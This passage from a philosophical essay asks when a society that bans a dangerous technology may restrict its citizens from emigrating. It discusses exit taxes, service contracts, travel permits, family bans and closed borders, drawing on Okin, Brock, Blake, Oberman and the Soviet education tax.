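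On either view, a society is entitled to impose a demanding ban partly because its border is open. If the imagined country closed its border to save the ban, it could no longer tell citizens who hate the ban that they are free to leave, which is the best answer it could give them.

But a country is not much like Nozick's communities. Most of its people were born there. Even if the first generation had moved there to live without the technology, after thirty years nobody under thirty would have made that choice. People who want to leave also need somewhere to go, and a foreign government may refuse them.

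Susan Moller Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) argues that a formal right to leave is of little use without a realistic way to leave, which women in many traditional groups are less likely than men to have. A girl who leaves school early, marries young and has no money of her own may be legally free to go but unable to do so. Fagan makes the related point that upbringing affects whether a person can even think of leaving as an option.

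The Amish let members leave, but a 1972 Supreme Court decision allows them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A sixteen-year-old who wants to become an engineer starts several years behind. A restraining society could do the same on a larger scale, without closing its border, by teaching children nothing they could use in the neighbour's industries. On Okin's view, it would have to keep teaching them the mathematics those industries require, even though some would use it to leave.

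None of this shows why people need a right to leave a country that treats them well. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, points out that if the right existed only to rescue people from persecution, Norwegians wouldn't have it, yet most people think it would be deeply wrong for Norway to ban emigration. Part of the explanation is that a ban would stop people from pursuing jobs and relationships abroad. Sharp adds that even in a good democracy, officials have far more power than ordinary citizens, and that being able to leave limits this power, much as the possibility of divorce limits a domineering spouse.

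If Sharp is right, a democratic government can't justify closing the border by telling citizens they can vote. The 48 percent of voters who oppose the imagined country's ban have already voted and lost. They can keep campaigning, but some will be old before they win.

### What do skilled people owe?

The philosophers Gillian Brock and Michael Blake, both liberals, argued over a milder restriction in *Debating Brain Drain* (2015). They were thinking of poor countries that train doctors who then emigrate.

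Brock would let such a country require skilled workers to serve for some years before emigrating. The government has to be legitimate, which for Brock means that it came to power democratically, cares about justice and makes an honest effort to respect human rights. Students would know the terms in advance and agree to them in exchange for their training. If a medical student signs up for three years of work at home, Brock argues, holding the new doctor to that promise is nothing like kidnapping.

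Blake thinks even this is illiberal. Patients in Malawi may badly need a doctor, but their need would not entitle Malawi to kidnap one from Japan, and Blake sees no great difference between that and forcing a Malawian doctor to stay. He also thinks the burden is unfair, because everyone owes something to fellow citizens, but the doctor has to give up control of where to live while others only pay tax. And a liberal state has to justify coercion to the person it coerces, which it can't do by saying that the person is useful to others. Blake's *In defence of departure* (2017) maintains that the right to leave holds even where suspending it would build stronger institutions.

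Oberman (2016), in *Emigration in a Time of Cholera*, thinks Brock and Blake are both partly wrong. Brock had compared a service requirement to waiting one's turn to get off a plane. Oberman replies that passengers queue so that everyone can get off sooner, whereas a doctor who has to stay for years gains nothing from the wait. Against Blake, Oberman says that most laws coerce one person for the benefit of another, as when governments require dentists to qualify in order to protect patients.

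Oberman would allow a restriction on skilled emigration under five conditions. There must be convincing evidence that the restriction is necessary to prevent severe harm, and that it will work. It must be proportionate. The people it restricts must have a duty to help their compatriots, and this duty must require them to stay. Someone has no duty to stay if they could help just as well by sending money home, or if staying would mean living in poverty or apart from their family.

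A restraining society that fears depletion would seldom meet these conditions. It is probably rich, so it could raise nurses' pay or recruit abroad instead. It could also change the policy that makes people leave. Oberman applies this point to East Germany. He grants that the Berlin Wall may have been necessary to keep society functioning under the East German government, but argues that the Wall was unnecessary because that government was unnecessary.

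The same reasoning makes it harder to justify limits on leaving when a technology ban only makes life at home more pleasant. Its supporters could soften the ban, and forcing others to stay and bear its burdens looks like using them. A ban that protects people elsewhere from being killed is different, since repealing it may not be acceptable. The two conditions about duties to help also matter less in that case, because the state is trying to stop specialists from harming others, and people can have a duty not to harm others without owing anyone their labour.

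Anna Stilz, another liberal philosopher, holds that people have a right to leave their country but keep their obligations to their compatriots when they go. According to Sam's *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation* (2023), she regards physical restrictions on leaving as generally impermissible but would allow a state to keep taxing emigrants' worldwide income so that they can't escape those obligations.

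Sam goes further and would permit restrictions on leaving as a last resort if the tax failed. Sam expects the threat of restrictions to make destination countries help collect the tax, since they would otherwise lose immigrants they want. That might work between a poor country and a rich one that feels a moral obligation to help. But the imagined country's neighbour could wait, because the threat would lead many of the people it wants to move there before the restrictions began.

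### Two taxes on educated emigrants

Governments and economists debated this kind of tax long before philosophers did. In *The brain drain and income taxation*, Bhagwati (1972) proposed that skilled migrants from poor countries pay an extra tax on what they earned in rich ones. In the best-known version, the rate was 10 percent for ten years, and the money would go to developing countries. The proposal did not restrict anyone from leaving, and no government adopted it.

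In August of the same year, the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their education. According to the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, visa offices posted price lists without any official announcement, and the charges ranged from 4,500 to 12,000 rubles depending on the diploma. Time's *Ransom for Soviet Jews?* reported 4,800 rubles for a teacher-training college and 21,000 for a doctorate. An average graduate earned 120 to 150 rubles a month, so the charge for a teacher was about three years' pay.

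The people who wanted to leave were mostly Jews, many of them hoping to go to Israel. One official told Time, "We are not in the business of training engineers for Israel." The government said it had granted exit visas to 99.5 percent of those who applied to go to Israel in 1972, according to JTA's *Soviet Union Defends Education Tax*. Even if accurate, that figure leaves out anyone who did not apply because they couldn't raise the money.

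In the United States, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny normal trade terms to communist countries that blocked emigration or charged more than a nominal sum for it. The Soviet leaders first promised exemptions from their emigration tax, then put it aside as the trade bill neared passage in 1974, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. But Congress also capped credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. The Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion, and they repudiated the trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell from nearly 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. American pressure had got rid of the tax, but officials could still refuse people permission to leave.

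Both taxes rest on the idea that people who were educated at public expense owe something when they leave. They differ in nearly everything else:

| | Bhagwati's proposal | Soviet education tax |
|---|---|---|
| When payment is due | Each year after the move | Before leaving |
| Amount | A share of the new income | A fixed price for each diploma |
| Someone who can't pay | Leaves, and owes little while earning little | Has to stay |
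| Effect of a long career at home | None, since the tax falls on later income | The debt could remain after years of work for the state |

Suppose an engineer earns $60,000 in the imagined country and could earn $80,000 next door. Under a tax like Bhagwati's, the engineer who moves pays $8,000 a year for ten years and is still $12,000 a year better off. A charge on the Soviet scale, three years' pay at home, would be $180,000, due before departure. Few young engineers have that much, and banks would be reluctant to lend it to someone about to emigrate.

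Bhagwati's tax would still keep some people at home. If the cost of the move and the value of staying add up to $15,000 a year, the tax makes an engineer who would otherwise leave stay. Singling out the skilled is also open to objection. Dumitru (2012), in *Skilled Migration*, contrasts the concern about brain drain with a human right that protects everyone whatever their skills. And the loss the tax is meant to repair may not exist. Schiff (2026), in *Brain Drain, Education Subsidy and the Bhagwati Tax*, finds that an open economy with the best education subsidy can end up with more education than a closed one, if its government gives emigrants' welfare the same weight as residents'.

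An opinion piece from the Cato Institute compares the American exit tax to the Soviet one. It points out that the charge proposed for Eduardo Saverin, a co-founder of Facebook who gave up his American citizenship, was thousands of times larger than any Soviet charge. But a tax on capital gains only collects what the owner would eventually owe at home. The piece's objection to a senator's plan to bar such people from ever returning is stronger, because a ban on return raises no revenue and only punishes people for leaving.

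### Seven restrictions for the imagined country

The imagined country's government could consider anything from a tax to a closed border:

| Restriction | Whom it binds | Did they consent? | Does it end? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit tax on capital gains | Owners of large unsold gains | No, but they would owe a similar tax at home | Yes, on payment | Yes, like any tax bill |
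| Service contract | People who accept funded training | Yes, if they had a fair alternative | Yes, after a fixed term | Yes, as a contract |
| Secrecy duty | People who learned protected secrets | Usually, when they took the job | When the secret is out or expires | Yes |
| Prosecution for forbidden work abroad | Citizens who do the work | Only through elections | On repeal, or usually on loss of citizenship | Yes, at a criminal trial |
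| Travel permits | A few hundred specialists | Rarely | Only if the law sets a limit | Only if officials must give reasons |
| Bans on families | Specialists' spouses and children | No | When the specialist's own restriction does | Possibly, but they have done nothing for it to examine |
| Closed border | Everyone | No | When the government decides | Hardly, since it makes no individual decisions |

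The exit tax is not illiberal if people can pay it in instalments. The founder with $9 million in gains can then leave while still owing the tax.

A service contract is acceptable on similar terms. Suppose the government spends $100,000 training a nurse who promises five years of work. If the nurse leaves after two years and repays $60,000, the contract has worked like a student loan. It becomes much worse if the government keeps the nurse's passport instead, or if poor students have no other way to train. Service contracts also do nothing to prevent relocation, because the 2,000 specialists trained before the ban and so never signed one, and the country is unlikely to pay to train their successors.

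Secrecy duties and criminal laws restrict what people do after they leave, so they limit leaving itself only mildly. A specialist can move to a neighboring country and teach mathematics without being prosecuted. These rules become dangerous when their wording is vague. A secrecy duty that covered everything a specialist knows would forbid that person to work at all, and Germany's original stem cell law left scientists unsure which conversations were crimes. A narrow version of either rule can be fairer than a permit because people know in advance what to avoid.

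The fifth step of the argument becomes convincing when applied to travel permits. Three hundred specialists are only 0.003 percent of the population, but each of them bears the full burden of the restriction, whether the trip is for a new job or a sister's wedding. They have to ask permission before every journey, which makes restriction the rule rather than the exception. On the committee's reasoning about state secrets, knowing how to build something dangerous can't be enough by itself to justify keeping a person in the country.

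Permits may also drive people out. Bhagwati recalls that in India in the 1950s and 1960s, bureaucrats decided whether academics could go abroad for conferences, and that many academics left the country. They left because working conditions were bad in general, so the permits were probably just one irritation among many. Still, specialists who have to plead for permission to attend a conference abroad have a reason to stay there the next time they are let out.

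A more defensible version would look like bail. The government would have to persuade a judge that a named specialist was about to do the forbidden work abroad and that the threat of prosecution would not prevent it. The order would last six months unless the judge renewed it. The government would need evidence against each person, so it could hold perhaps five people this way but not three hundred.

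Stopping a specialist's family from leaving, as China reportedly now does with some AI executives' families, is never acceptable. The spouse and children have no dangerous knowledge and never agreed to be restricted. They give the government leverage because the specialist loves them, which is also why hostage-takers choose relatives. A closed border treats ten million people in nearly the same way. The government stops dentists and nurses from leaving because of what a few others might do, or because it wants their taxes.

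Not every limit on leaving is illiberal, so the fifth step is false as a general claim. But closed borders and family bans are illiberal, and permits usually are, and a government would turn to these measures once milder ones had failed to stop an outflow. A defender of the argument can restate it to cover only these measures without weakening it much.

### Does the risk of catastrophe justify more?

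Governments already quarantine people who have done nothing wrong if they carry a dangerous infection, and Oberman uses this to show that freedom of movement isn't absolute. Confining a specialist to one country for a while may seem no worse than quarantine if the specialist's departure could help cause a disaster that kills millions.

The comparison with quarantine has limits. A specialist can choose not to build the technology, while an infected traveller can't choose not to infect other passengers, so the law can forbid the building without restricting travel. Quarantine also lasts only days or weeks, while a society that gives up a technology intends its ban to be permanent. A travel restriction could be shorter than the ban, since a specialist's knowledge goes out of date. Taiwan's travel rules, for instance, can apply for up to three years after a person leaves the job.

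Almost any measure also passes the test of proportion once the possible harm is large enough. The one-in-a-million risk from the engineer's departure in the earlier example comes to 8,000 expected deaths worldwide. Compared with that, imprisoning the engineer for life would seem proportionate, and so would holding the engineer's children. Protection against such measures therefore has to come from other conditions, above all evidence that a restriction is necessary and will work.

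The size of the danger matters less here than how much the restriction reduces it. Suppose the technology has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone once somebody builds it. If a neighbouring country can build it without the 200 specialists who want to leave, holding them back leaves the danger at 5 percent and postpones it slightly. If nobody can build it without them, holding them back could remove most of the danger.

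In the second case, a temporary travel restriction would be justified if the government could show that banning the work itself wouldn't be enough. The government should also compensate the specialists in full, though Oberman would not insist on this for a country too poor to afford it. This second case is rare. Nuclear physics might have fit it for a year or two in the 1940s, but AI in 2026 doesn't, because several countries have laboratories that can train powerful systems.

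Someone certain that catastrophe is coming may find these conditions too strict. Oberman puts the burden of proof on the government and, for restrictions on skilled emigration, asks for wide agreement among experts that the harm is real. Waiting for that agreement could be fatal if the technology's harm cannot be undone. But governments have often been certain of dangers that did not exist, and the people they kept from leaving could not get those years back. A reasonable compromise would be to accept weaker evidence for mild measures, such as a ban on working on the technology, and to require much stronger evidence before stopping anyone at the border.

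### Do narrow limits stay narrow?

Blake worries that a state that builds the means to enforce one justified exit restriction will look for other uses for them, and that a government that is decent today may not be in twenty years.

*How governments are weaponising travel bans to silence dissent* (Zawahir, Panait and Rizvi, 2026) describes governments using exceptions for national security and public order, which also appear in Article 12, against journalists and critics. Algerian security agencies issue travel bans without formal court oversight. Saudi Arabia imprisoned Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds, for tweets supporting women's rights, and gave her an eight-year travel ban on her release. Indian officials stopped the photojournalist Sanna Irshad Mattoo from flying to New York to collect a Pulitzer Prize.

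Zawahir and colleagues looked for abuses, so their cases can't show how often a narrow limit stays narrow. The record in two democracies is more mixed. In 1952 the American State Department refused a passport to the chemist Linus Pauling, who wanted to attend a scientific meeting in London, because of his politics. It treated many suspected communists the same way, extending the limit well beyond spies, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that it had no authority to do so.

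In March 2020, Australia forbade its citizens to leave without an exemption, to keep them from bringing covid home. This was about as broad as an exit restriction can be. A federal court upheld it, and the government lifted it for vaccinated citizens in November 2021. Australia did not go on to create anything like a permanent system of exit permits. But the government never meant the restriction to be permanent, and millions of voters with relatives abroad wanted it gone.

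A few hundred specialists have no such weight at an election, and a permanent ban does not expire. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that officials extend a travel restriction to some new group. The chance that they do so at least once is 23 percent over five years and 79 percent over thirty. A restriction that is tolerable during a short pause could therefore be too risky under a lasting ban.

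Some safeguards would lower the yearly chance. Parliament could cap the number of people under restriction and publish the count every month, and judges could decide each case with a lawyer arguing for the specialist. Expiry dates help less than they seem to, as the German flight tax of 1931 showed. The specialists are among the few people who can tell voters that the ban has stopped working or that inspectors are looking for the wrong machines, and they may keep quiet if the officials they would embarrass also decide whether they can travel.
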